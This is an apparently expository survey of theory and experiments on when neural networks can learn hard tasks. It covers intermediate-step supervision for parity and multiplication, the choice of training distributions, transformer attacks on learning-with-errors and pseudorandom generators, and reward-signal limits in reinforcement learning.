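In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that intermediate steps let a neural network learn a problem that is otherwise unlearnable. They studied how a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, learns the parity of a hidden half of its inputs. The network multiplies these inputs in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, so the steps form a tree. With a label for every step, SGD learns the parity in a polynomial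 number of updates. The bound is exponential in the number of earlier values that a single step depends on, so the guarantee is useful only if that number stays small.

During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps even when it would have got them wrong, which is called teacher forcing. At test time it has to use its own steps, and one mistake can cause errors in later ones. Wies and colleagues showed that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of 31 steps fails 0.01% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 0.31% of the time.

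They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. A transformer trained without intermediate steps had learned nothing about a 32-bit problem after more than two million updates, but one trained with them learned it easily.

The theorem extends beyond parity to every function computable in polynomial time. For each one, a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the function, and each gate's output can serve as an intermediate step. The network can learn the function efficiently when trained with all these outputs as labels. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn all of these functions from the final answers alone.

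Even a linear model is enough, as Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved. A linear model cannot compute the parity of two bits in one go. But if it writes a token (a unit of text, here 0 or 1) after each calculation, rounding to 0 or 1 makes the whole process nonlinear. With seven hidden bits, for example, it can find the parity by writing three tokens:

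1. It writes 1 if at least four of the hidden bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.
2. It subtracts 4 from the count if the first token is 1, and writes 1 if at least 2 remain.
3. It also subtracts 2 if the second token is 1, and writes 1 if at least 1 remains.

If five of the bits are 1, the tokens are 1, 0, 1 (five in binary), and the last token shows that the count is odd. Ten tokens are enough for 1,023 hidden bits. These steps are even easier to learn than a running product because the first is a majority vote, so it correlates with each hidden bit individually.

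Malach defines the length complexity of a task as the number of intermediate tokens a model needs for it. Shorter chains can make each step harder to learn. If every step multiplies up to k inputs, a parity on n inputs takes about n/k steps, but the statistical-query complexity of learning one step grows roughly like (n/k)ᵏ. With 100 inputs, going from k = 2 to k = 10 cuts the chain from about 50 steps to 10 but raises the statistical-query complexity of each step from about 2,500 to 10¹⁰.

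Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update with teacher forcing. At the start, the attention layer, which decides how much each earlier value counts, weights them all equally. The gradient then contains the product of every pair of earlier values, multiplied by the correct result of the step. This is always 1 for the pair that the step should combine and averages to nearly zero for other pairs, so the update raises the weights on the right pair. With d inputs, this signal in the gradient is of order 1/d², and slightly more than d² examples are enough to detect it.

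Kim and Suzuki built part of the solution into this network. They fixed the layer after the attention layer so that it turns the average of two values into their product, which leaves only the right positions to be learned. The error bound also shrinks very slowly, so it means little for 64 inputs.

Their experiments are more informative at that size. They trained on 100,000 examples with 64 bits, 32 of them hidden. With teacher forcing, the model learned the task. When it had to build on its own steps during training, it improved on the early steps but then became unstable, and its answers never beat guessing. A filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones carried some information fixed this. In theory, this version needs log₂ k updates for k hidden bits, or five for 32. Because it still uses a label for every step, it shows that a model can learn the task without teacher forcing,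 but doesn't show whether it can learn without step labels.

### When one rule produces every step

Language models use the same weights for every token they write. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) base a general theory on this in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In their setup, an unknown rule takes the text so far and adds one token, and after T repetitions the last token is the answer. The learner sees either the whole chain or only the answer.

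When the training data includes the whole chain of intermediate steps, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning. A chain of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 examples, each pairing the preceding text with the next token. If an efficient algorithm can fit the rule that generates each token to these examples, it can learn the whole task. Linear programming can efficiently fit a rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the last d bits passes a threshold.

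No efficient algorithm can learn the same task from answers alone if threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn, which they are if RSA is secure. This holds whatever kind of predictor the algorithm outputs. Joshi and colleagues show that repeating one threshold rule can imitate such a circuit gate by gate, so an algorithm that learned the task from answers alone could also learn the circuit.

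Seeing the chain can also reduce the number of examples needed. In general, that number can grow in proportion to T when the learner sees only answers, but only like log T when it sees the steps. Joshi and colleagues don't know whether this difference exists for threshold rules, so the proven advantage for those rules is in computation. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) use the same framework to study how the number of examples needed depends on the chain's length.

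Joshi and colleagues also describe a class of rules that can carry out any computer program. They represent the program as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows a fixed table of instructions. Each written step reveals one entry in the table, which makes learning easy because the learner can copy the entries down. The number of examples needed depends on the length of the program and hardly at all on how long it runs, although the log of steps in each example may be very long.

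### Which scratchpads help

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines the globality degree of a task to predict when a transformer needs a scratchpad, a space where it writes intermediate results. The globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the input, carry noticeable information about the answer. Parity over a hidden subset of k inputs has globality degree k when k is at most half the number of inputs, because any k − 1 inputs carry no noticeable information about the answer.

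Another example in the same paper uses a graph, a set of points joined by links, that is either one loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n points. The model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 training steps, and the task also became rapidly harder for larger models as n grew.

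Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer, trained from random weights, can efficiently do better than guessing only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They proved this limit, which they call the globality barrier, for a variant of the loop task with one or three loops, where training has limited precision and uses gradients averaged over all possible inputs. Experiments support the general claim, but it remains unproven.

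Abbe and colleagues then compared several ways of using a scratchpad. They proved that, for the same loop task, a scratchpad doesn't help if the model can write anything in it and the loss depends only on the final answer. The proof assumes random starting weights, so it does not cover a pretrained model that already writes useful steps some of the time and could learn from a reward for correct answers.

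A scratchpad with labelled steps can overcome the barrier. For parity, a running product lowers the globality to 2. For the loops, the model can list the points in order around the loop, starting from one of the given points, which lowers the globality to 3. Transformers learned both tasks with these scratchpads.

Models trained with intermediate steps may not learn a general procedure. In one experiment, a model trained on walks of six steps solved walks of that length perfectly but failed on walks of 12. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by letting the model see only the question and its latest step, so that it had to learn a rule for getting from one step to the next. With this "inductive scratchpad", the model also solved the longer walks. A similar method let models trained on parities of up to 30 bits handle 50 or 55 bits, and models trained on 10-digit addition handle 18 digits.

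### Multiplication with and without steps

Multiplying long numbers is a more familiar test. To compute 12 × 34, a person might write 48 + 360, then add to get 408. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model, on 808,000 problems of each size. They compared training on answers alone, training on written steps, and a method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them.

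| Training data | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The gradual method deletes eight more tokens from the start of the written steps with each pass through the data. A 9 × 9 problem has 246 such tokens, so removing them all takes about 31 passes. The model then answers without writing any steps, 11 times as fast as the model that writes them.

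This training is fragile. It failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass. Of two 9 × 9 runs that differed only in random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. On 11 × 11 problems the model could not learn to do every step internally, but it reached over 70% accuracy with some steps still written out.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines much smaller, two-layer transformers to find out why training on answers alone fails. On multiplying two 4-digit numbers, training that gradually removed the intermediate steps gave 100% accuracy, while training on answers alone gave less than 1%. A 12-layer model trained on answers alone did no better.

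The model trained on answers learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit of the product first, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between, which depend on many products of one digit from each number. The fourth-lowest digit, for instance, depends on ten of these, either directly or through carries. The successful model computed such products in its first layer, stored them at different positions in the text, and collected the ones it needed in its second layer. The model trained on answers showed no sign of this structure.

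Bai and colleagues concluded that training was stuck in a local optimum, though a flat loss can also mean slow progress, as it does for sparse parities. To test their explanation, they added a second objective that trained the model to predict, from its internal state, the running total used to compute each digit. The model then reached perfect accuracy without seeing written steps. The second objective is still step-by-step supervision, because the researchers had to know which totals mattered. *SIM-CoT* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that reason in internal states instead of text, and reports that supervising each internal step makes training more stable.

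The difficulty may also come partly from how the problem is laid out. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the relevant digits are far apart only because people write numbers in a single line. If the products of individual digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each operation involves only neighbouring values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The grid removes much of the difficulty without any written intermediate steps, but its designers had to understand how multiplication works.

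### Is the network unable, or does training fail?

Written steps let the model do more computation before it answers, and they also provide more labels to train on. These two benefits are easy to confuse.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so the extra computation from writing intermediate steps matters for some tasks. Abbe and colleagues recount that, under some technical assumptions, in one pass such a transformer can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can, whereas one that writes enough steps can compute any polynomial-time function. Theorists suspect that these circuits cannot decide whether points in a large graph are connected. If so, no training method could make a fixed-depth transformer do it in one pass for graphs of every size.

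For parity and 4 × 4 multiplication, learning depends on having labels for the intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki included a model that took as many steps as the others but had a label only for the final answer. It learned nothing, although it had the same room to compute. Bai and colleagues' two-layer model multiplied correctly in one pass after the intermediate steps were gradually removed from training. A network of that size can therefore multiply correctly, but training on answers alone did not produce suitable weights.

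Deng and colleagues attribute the 11 × 11 failure to the model's limited capacity, but a gentler schedule might have worked.

A model's need for written steps can also change with training. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to multiply two 9-digit numbers, gradually removing the written steps, and the final model solved 99% of these problems without writing any. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, far fewer than the number of steps in the written calculation.

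### Who supplies the steps?

Writing the running product for a parity requires knowing the hidden subset, and anyone who knows the subset can compute the answer with a one-line program. The same is true of multiplication, where a script generated the worked solutions. Malach makes a similar point about the theory, noting that the difficulty remains because someone must provide long records of the computation, which may be expensive or impossible to get. These results show that training can transfer a known procedure into a network, but they leave open whether it can discover one.

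Transferring a procedure is still useful when people can write out solutions but cannot write a program that produces them, as with school mathematics word problems. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on these problems. It solved 38% of the test problems after training on answers alone, 68% after training with written steps, and 51% after training that gradually removed the steps. The gap is much smaller than for long multiplication, perhaps because the problems are short and the pretrained model already had some of the skills it needed.

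Researchers don't yet know how few worked solutions would be enough. Wies and colleagues used step labels in proportion to the length of the input, and asked whether a constant number could give a similar advantage. Joshi and colleagues asked how many full chains of steps a learner needs if it also has unlimited questions with final answers. This matters in practice because final answers are often much cheaper to collect than good worked solutions.

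A model can sometimes learn a hard task from answers alone, given the right examples. Deng and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, from training data that mixed short multiplications with long ones.

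## How much depends on the training data?

Mixing easy examples with hard ones can help because a target's difficulty depends on the input distribution, meaning the probability of each possible input. Gradient training fails on large parities when all inputs are equally likely, but it can learn them under some other distributions.

The definition of PAC learning hides how much depends on the training data, because a PAC learner must succeed on every distribution. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (2026) points out that these include distributions from which drawing even one example takes more than polynomial time. Developers often have some choice over their training data, so it matters which choices make a target learnable.

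### Parity with biased inputs

Suppose the label y is x₁x₂x₃ and there are 100 independent inputs. If each input has mean zero, no single input correlates with the label. Now suppose each has mean 0.5, so that it equals +1 three-quarters of the time. The label then has mean 0.5³ = 0.125. The covariance between x₁ and y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

E[x₁y] − E[x₁]E[y] = E[x₂x₃] − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5² − 0.5⁴ = 0.1875

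An irrelevant input such as x₄ is independent of the label, so their covariance is zero. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error is about 0.03, small enough to pick out the three relevant inputs one at a time.

Writing each relevant input as its mean plus a deviation, xᵢ = 0.5 + zᵢ, shows what the bias does to the target:

x₁x₂x₃ = 0.125 + 0.25(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 0.5(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃

The linear terms let SGD find each relevant input separately, so the parity becomes a staircase with leap 1 instead of 3.

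For k relevant inputs with mean μ, the covariance is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1). With k = 25 and μ = 0.5 this is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so a moderate bias does not help with a large parity. The covariance is largest when μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1). For k = 25 this gives μ ≈ 0.96, which raises the covariance to 0.03 but leaves only one input in 50 equal to −1.

Flipping a random 5% of the labels does little harm here, because it only multiplies every covariance with the label by 0.9. Noisy parity seems to be hard for every algorithm when the inputs are uniform, but when they are suitably biased, the hidden subset can be found by checking which inputs correlate with the label.

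*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses a distribution with an even stronger signal. Half of the examples are uniform. In the other half, all k relevant inputs share a value, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Because k is odd, the label equals that value, so each relevant input has a correlation of ½ with the label over the whole dataset. Daniely and Malach proved that a network with one hidden layer can find the relevant inputs in its first gradient step and then learn the parity. A linear model on a fixed set of features would need exponentially many features or exponentially large weights to do the same.

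The proof covers only very small subsets, with k at most about n^(1/10). It also has a practical drawback, since generating the data requires already knowing the hidden subset, whereas giving every input the same bias does not.

Daniely and Malach also trained networks to tell whether the sum of three handwritten digits was even or odd. A network with 512 hidden neurons reached almost 80% accuracy, while linear models barely beat guessing. The digits were random, so the experiment does not test the special distribution.

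### Easy examples first

A curriculum presents easier examples before harder ones. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies datasets in which a small share ρ of the inputs are sparse, meaning that most of their entries are +1, and the rest are drawn uniformly at random. In its curriculum, the model trains on the sparse inputs first and then on the whole dataset. Sorting the data only requires counting the −1s in each input.

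In a randomly mixed batch, a 1% share of sparse examples contributes little to the average gradient. If the network trains on them alone first, it can find the hidden subset and then fit the rest of the data. Abbe and colleagues proved that this curriculum needs about d steps when there are d inputs and the hidden subset has a fixed size. If the share of sparse examples, ρ, shrinks faster than 1/d³ and the subset has at least six members, noisy SGD on the shuffled data needs more steps than that for any fully connected network with about d weights. With 100 inputs, 1/d³ is one sparse example in a million. The curriculum needs enough of these rare examples, so it may still require a very large dataset even though it takes fewer steps.

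Their experiments used much larger shares of sparse inputs. The target was the product of five inputs out of 100, and the sparse inputs had on average one −1 each. Of the shares they tried, ρ = 1% gave the largest reduction in the number of examples needed, but the curriculum slowed training when half the data was sparse. With a million examples, the network learned the target even from only uniform inputs, so at this size the curriculum made training more efficient but was not essential.

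The curriculum's benefit also depended on the target. It helped with x₁⋯x₅ + ½x₁⋯x₆ but barely helped with ½(x₁x₂ + x₁⋯x₆). The curriculum seems mainly to speed up learning of the term with the fewest inputs, and in the second target that term, x₁x₂, is already easy to learn.

### Training on one distribution to succeed on another

In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) study how a mismatch between training and test data can help learning, although engineers usually treat such mismatches as a problem. The learner trains on correctly labelled inputs from a distribution D′ and has to do well on a different distribution D. Medvedev and colleagues argue that the overall mixture of training examples matters more than their order.

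In their main experiment, they trained an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden neurons on 64 million fresh examples to predict the parity of 25 bits out of 50, and tested it on uniform inputs. They compared three training distributions: uniform inputs, inputs with mean 0.96, and an even mixture of the two. Only the mixture produced a network that predicted the labels of uniform inputs, and it also worked when 2% or 5% of the training labels were wrong. Biased inputs reveal which 25 bits matter, but nearly all of them contain only a few −1s, so training on them alone gives a network little information about inputs with many.

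The experiment went much better than the theory guarantees. Medvedev and colleagues also proved that a simplified form of gradient descent learns noisy parities from a similar mixture, but their bound on the number of examples grows like d⁹, where d is the number of inputs. For 50 inputs, d⁹ is about 2 × 10¹⁵, even without the other factors in the bound.

How much a good training distribution helps depends on what its designer knows. A designer who knows the target function can encode a description of it in the inputs. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a specially built network can learn any function that a polynomial-size circuit computes this way, by decoding the description and ignoring the labels. They call this a form of cheating and ask whether an ordinary network could learn every such function from a well-chosen distribution, which is still an open question.

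A more realistic designer knows only what kind of target to expect, such as "some parity". That is enough to choose helpful training data for parities, and also for targets that depend in an arbitrary way on a few of the inputs. For the latter, Medvedev and colleagues mixed uniform data with data in which each input had its own random bias. On a target that used nine of 50 inputs, this mixture made ordinary SGD far more efficient.

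Choosing the training data well does not make every target learnable. Choosing a training distribution in advance is essentially equivalent to listing inputs and asking for their labels. Under cryptographic assumptions, some constant-depth circuits are hard to learn even if the learner can choose each input after seeing the labels of earlier ones. So no training data chosen independently of the target can make all polynomial-size networks learnable. For some other targets, such as small decision trees, an efficient algorithm can learn from well-chosen data, but nobody has shown that gradient descent can.

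*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows a related result: even for learners that adapt optimally to their training distribution, a class of targets can be learnable from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution. A mismatch can also help with less extreme problems. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when data come from several sources, the best training proportions can differ from the test proportions.

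Gradually removing written steps also changes the training distribution. *Learning through Internalization* gives evidence that the gradual schedule may be unnecessary, because transformers can learn from one fixed mixture of long and short chains of steps. But the resulting shortcuts can generalise poorly. When a model had to track the state of a simple machine for 25 steps, its accuracy on inputs distributed differently from the training data fell as it learned to omit more of the written steps.

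### Modular arithmetic

In modular addition, the model adds a list of numbers and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed modulus q. Parity is the case q = 2. Earlier experiments had succeeded with at most six numbers and moduli up to 1,000. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add as many as 128 numbers, with moduli up to 974,269.

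The main change was to include lists with many zeros in the training data. An ordinary random list of 16 numbers modulo 257 contains a zero only 6% of the time, so ordinary training data almost never includes an easier version of the problem. With the new data, the transformers first learned to add lists with few nonzero numbers, then lists with more. The tests used ordinary random lists.

| Task | Modulus | Margin of error allowed | Accuracy with ordinary data | Accuracy with easier examples added |
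|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 16 numbers | 257 | 0.5% of q | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| Add 128 numbers | 257 | 0.5% of q | 1.3% | 96.1% |
| Multiply 16 numbers | 257 | 1% of q | 2% | 98% |
| Multiply 64 numbers | 257 | 1% of q | 2% | 65% |
| Multiply 16 numbers | 3,329 | 1% of q | 2% | 3% |
| Parity of 256 bits | 2 | none | 50.2% | 99.4% |

All the scores with ordinary data are about what guessing would give. The margin of error matters when the modulus is large. For 128 numbers modulo 974,269, the model scored 93.3%, but an answer could be off by more than 4,800 and still count as correct. In the parity task, the easier examples were shorter lists, and the label depended on every bit, so the model did not have to find a hidden subset.

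Zeros may help because they leave fewer entries varying at once. Saxena and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the zeros with another fixed number, such as 160. Sums with 160 are large, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from small sums wrapping around the modulus fewer times.

They also changed the loss. The model's answer is a point in the plane, and the correct answers lie on a circle. A model that has learned nothing minimises its squared error by always outputting the centre, so the new loss penalises points near the centre. The penalty made little difference when adding 16 or 32 numbers but helped on harder tasks.

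A fixed mixture of easy and hard lists was also more reliable than a curriculum. With 128 numbers modulo 257, eight runs averaged 95.8% with the fixed mixture and 85.1% with the best curriculum that Saxena and colleagues found. The curriculum's results varied much more from run to run. With 16 numbers, the two did equally well.

Changing the data also has drawbacks. According to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), training on sparse lists adds errors on ordinary ones, and success depends on details such as the initial weights. The paper's method keeps the ordinary data and adds a second objective, predicting the sum modulo a multiple of q. This value determines the sum modulo q but wraps around fewer times. Accuracy was at least as good as with sparse lists, so learning this target does not strictly require special data.

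### Learning with errors

Modular addition is a main obstacle for neural networks that attack the learning with errors problem. The attacker sees random lists a, each labelled with a noisy value of a·s modulo q, and has to find the secret list s. If the entries of s are all 0 or 1, a·s is the sum of some of the entries of a, so the network has to learn which entries to add and how to add them modulo q.

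*SALSA* (Wenger, 2022) trained transformers to predict the labels for one secret. Even a half-trained model with inaccurate predictions can reveal the secret, because if changing one entry of *a* tends to change the model's output, the secret probably has a 1 in that position.

*NoMod* (2025) summarises how far these attacks have gone. The original SALSA handled secrets of up to 128 entries with at most four ones, and needed millions of examples. There are only about 10.7 million such secrets of length 128, so a computer could try them all. A 2023 version, PICANTE, reached 350 entries with about 35 ones, which allows about 10⁴⁸ possible secrets. A later version, VERDE, extended the attack to other kinds of secret.

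Much of the improvement came from preprocessing the data before training. PICANTE uses lattice reduction, a standard technique that combines examples so that many of the numbers in *a* become small, although the errors grow. The transformer then trains on an easier input distribution, which the attacker can produce without choosing any of the original inputs.

Some positions in a still contain large, random-looking numbers after this step. Researchers call the secret's entries in those positions "cruel bits", and the number of nonzero cruel bits determines how many terms are in the modular sum the model has to learn. For years, attacks of this kind could handle only three nonzero cruel bits. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) raises this to eight by using larger datasets and repeating examples.

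Saxena and colleagues tested their modified loss on a simplified version of the problem that leaves out the errors. For secrets of 64 entries with six 1s, 15–20% of training runs recovered the secret, and none did with the ordinary loss. With 256 entries, they report recovering secrets with at most four 1s. Without errors, Gaussian elimination can find a 64-entry secret from little more than 64 examples, so this was a test of what transformers can learn and not an attack on the real problem. They expect the method to work with errors too, since Wenger's earlier attack did.

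### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

A pseudorandom number generator follows a fixed rule but produces numbers that look random. One of the simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number is a times the previous one plus c, modulo m. They tested the models on values of a and c that were not in the training data. With a fixed modulus, the models could predict these sequences for m up to 2³². When the test modulus was also new, the largest they reached was 2¹⁶, by a looser standard of 60% accuracy. One layer was enough for a small fixed modulus, but new moduli required at least three.

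The transformers exploited a known weakness of these generators, which is that the low binary digits repeat sooner than the high ones. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, the sequence starting from 1 is 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, then repeats. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the middle digit every four, and the first digit every eight. A trained transformer copies the low digits from the number that came 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two steps earlier, and works out the remaining digits from several earlier numbers. Its accuracy therefore jumps each time the length of the sequence in its input reaches another power of two.

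Permuted congruential generators hide this pattern by shifting, combining and rotating the digits of the internal number and outputting only some of them. Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* that transformers can predict these too, with moduli up to 2²². The largest model had 52 million parameters and trained on about 5 billion tokens. On simpler generators that output one binary digit at a time, a model was right 95% of the time after seeing about 256 outputs.

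Models needed easier data to learn larger moduli. At m = 2²⁰, a model trained from random weights was still at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. Starting from a model trained on m = 2¹⁸ removed the long plateau. Mixing in sequences from a smaller modulus, starting at 1% of the data and falling to zero, helped less alone but improved results further when combined with the pretrained weights.

The pretrained weights helped because much of what the model learns about binary digits is the same for every modulus. Without them, the model failed within a fixed training budget, but it might have succeeded with longer training. At m = 2¹⁸, Tao and Barkeshli trained a smaller model from scratch for 400,000 steps to compare how its weights and those of a pretrained model developed.

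The main obstacle at larger sizes is sequence length. The model needs a sequence of about ½√m outputs to exceed 90% accuracy, or 1,024 outputs when m = 2²². The default generator in NumPy, a popular Python library, has m = 2¹²⁸. If the same rule held, a transformer would need 2⁶³ outputs, or about 9 billion billion.

### What this means for cryptography

Learning with errors is assumed to be hard when the secret is long, its entries are uniformly random modulo q, and q is not too large. None of these experiments refutes that assumption, because the secrets the transformers recovered were mostly zeros and usually short. The results still matter for systems that use sparse secrets, such as some designs for computing on encrypted data, and are a reason to avoid the sparsest secrets.

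An attacker who has to accept random inputs also doesn't get the benefits of well-chosen data. If attackers could choose the lists in learning with errors, they could set one entry to about q/2 and the rest to zero. For a secret of 0s and 1s, the label would then be close to either 0 or q/2, which would reveal one entry of the secret. The hardness assumption concerns random lists, so attackers are not given such labels. Lattice reduction can bring random lists closer to this form, but it increases the errors in the labels.

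The designers of the generators in these experiments wanted them to pass statistical tests, not to be secure, and cryptographers could already break them. For NumPy's generator, Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack that finds the internal state from only 64 outputs, although it requires the multiplier and can take 20,000 hours of processor time. The transformers did not need the multiplier, but they handled far smaller generators. A transformer's failure to predict a generator is therefore weak evidence that the generator is secure.

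## When can a reward for success teach a behaviour that is rare at the start?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, so the model has to produce something worth rewarding before the reward can have an effect. If it almost never does, training that rewards only final results makes almost no progress. Training can still succeed if partial progress is also rewarded, or if the data include easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

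### The gradient of a reward for success

Suppose a model with weights w gives response y the probability π(y), and the reward r(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. The expected reward is then the success probability:

p = Σ_y π(y) r(y)

The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

∇p = Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is the policy gradient, which training estimates from a sample of the model's responses. The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. Incorrect responses have a reward of 0 and drop out of the sum. If g₊ is the average of ∇log π(y) over the correct responses, what remains is

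∇p = p · g₊

The gradient is therefore proportional to the success probability p, and a response the model never samples contributes nothing to the estimate. Supervised training on a correct response y* instead follows ∇log π(y*), which doesn't have the factor p, so it can give a strong signal even when the model would almost never write y*.

Most methods subtract the average reward from each reward, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Failures then count too. If g₋ is the average of ∇log π(y) over the incorrect responses, the same gradient can be written as

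∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. It then divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which amplifies rare successes. A single success among 64 responses gets a weight of about 8, while each failure gets about −0.13. If every response fails, however, all the differences are zero and the group gives no signal.

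### Twenty steps in a row

If a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With groups of 64 samples, only about one group in 16,000 contains a success.

Now suppose a checker can judge each step as soon as the model writes it. The model repeats each step until it is right, then moves on to the next. Each step takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 40 attempts. As with labelled steps for parity, the numbers of attempts for each step add instead of multiplying.

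An outcome reward is given only for the final result, while a process reward is given for individual steps. Providing a process reward is easier for people than writing a worked solution, because they only have to recognise a correct step. But for many tasks, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a step is correct.

Another way to shorten the search is to start the model partway through a known solution. With 15 of the 20 steps filled in, the success probability rises to 1 in 32, so a group of 64 contains two successes on average. Once the model has learned the last five steps, the filled-in part can shrink to the first ten, and so on until the model starts from the first step. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent methods, POPE and PrefixRL, that use partial solutions to make hard problems easier.

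### When rewards barely vary

Many rewards are scores on a scale. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound that covers these too. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gradient of the average reward V for a single prompt satisfies

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Nγσ^(2/3)

Here N is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how strongly the weights can affect the model's outputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. The bound does not depend on the average reward. If nearly every response to a prompt scores −0.8, the gradient is close to zero even though the responses could score much higher. Reducing σ by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of 100.

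This can easily happen when a task is unlike the pretraining data or when developers want to reverse an existing habit. In both cases, almost all of the model's responses may be about equally bad.

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were low on average and barely varied. Reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. The more such prompts a dataset contained, the worse reinforcement learning did compared with supervised training.

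Raising the learning rate, sampling outputs more randomly and adding a bonus for varied outputs did not solve the problem. The Adam optimiser did not solve it either, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, in which prompts with varied rewards still dominate. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

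The spread of rewards also matters when a second model supplies them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to a model's initial responses, both the score and the true quality of the responses improve slowly. A more accurate reward model can therefore lead to slower improvement than a less accurate one. For example, a reward model that ranks every response correctly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51 gives a weaker signal than one that makes a few mistakes but spreads its scores widely. The best reward model also depends on the model being trained, since the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

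Varied rewards do not guarantee a useful gradient. On parity tasks, guessing is right half the time, so a reward of 0 or 1 varies as much as it can, but the gradient is still tiny.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a model assigns to responses that would earn the reward, measured before reinforcement learning. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes good coverage as necessary and sufficient for success both in reinforcement learning and in sampling many responses and keeping the best. The paper argues that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, improves coverage as a side effect. But the pretraining loss can be a poor guide to how well later training will work.

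Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage by changing it. The target behaviour was to produce one exact line from the film *Forrest Gump*. They trained one variant of each of four small language models towards the line and another away from it. They then applied reinforcement learning to the variants and the unmodified models, rewarding only the complete line. The table shows how often each model produced the line in 10,000 samples, before and after reinforcement learning.

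| Model | Trained towards the line | Unmodified | Trained away from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Every model that started at a rate of zero stayed at zero, including the unmodified version of the largest model. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for 40 training steps and then learned the line almost perfectly. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose about twentyfold, so longer training might have succeeded, although Clay and colleagues describe it as a complete failure.

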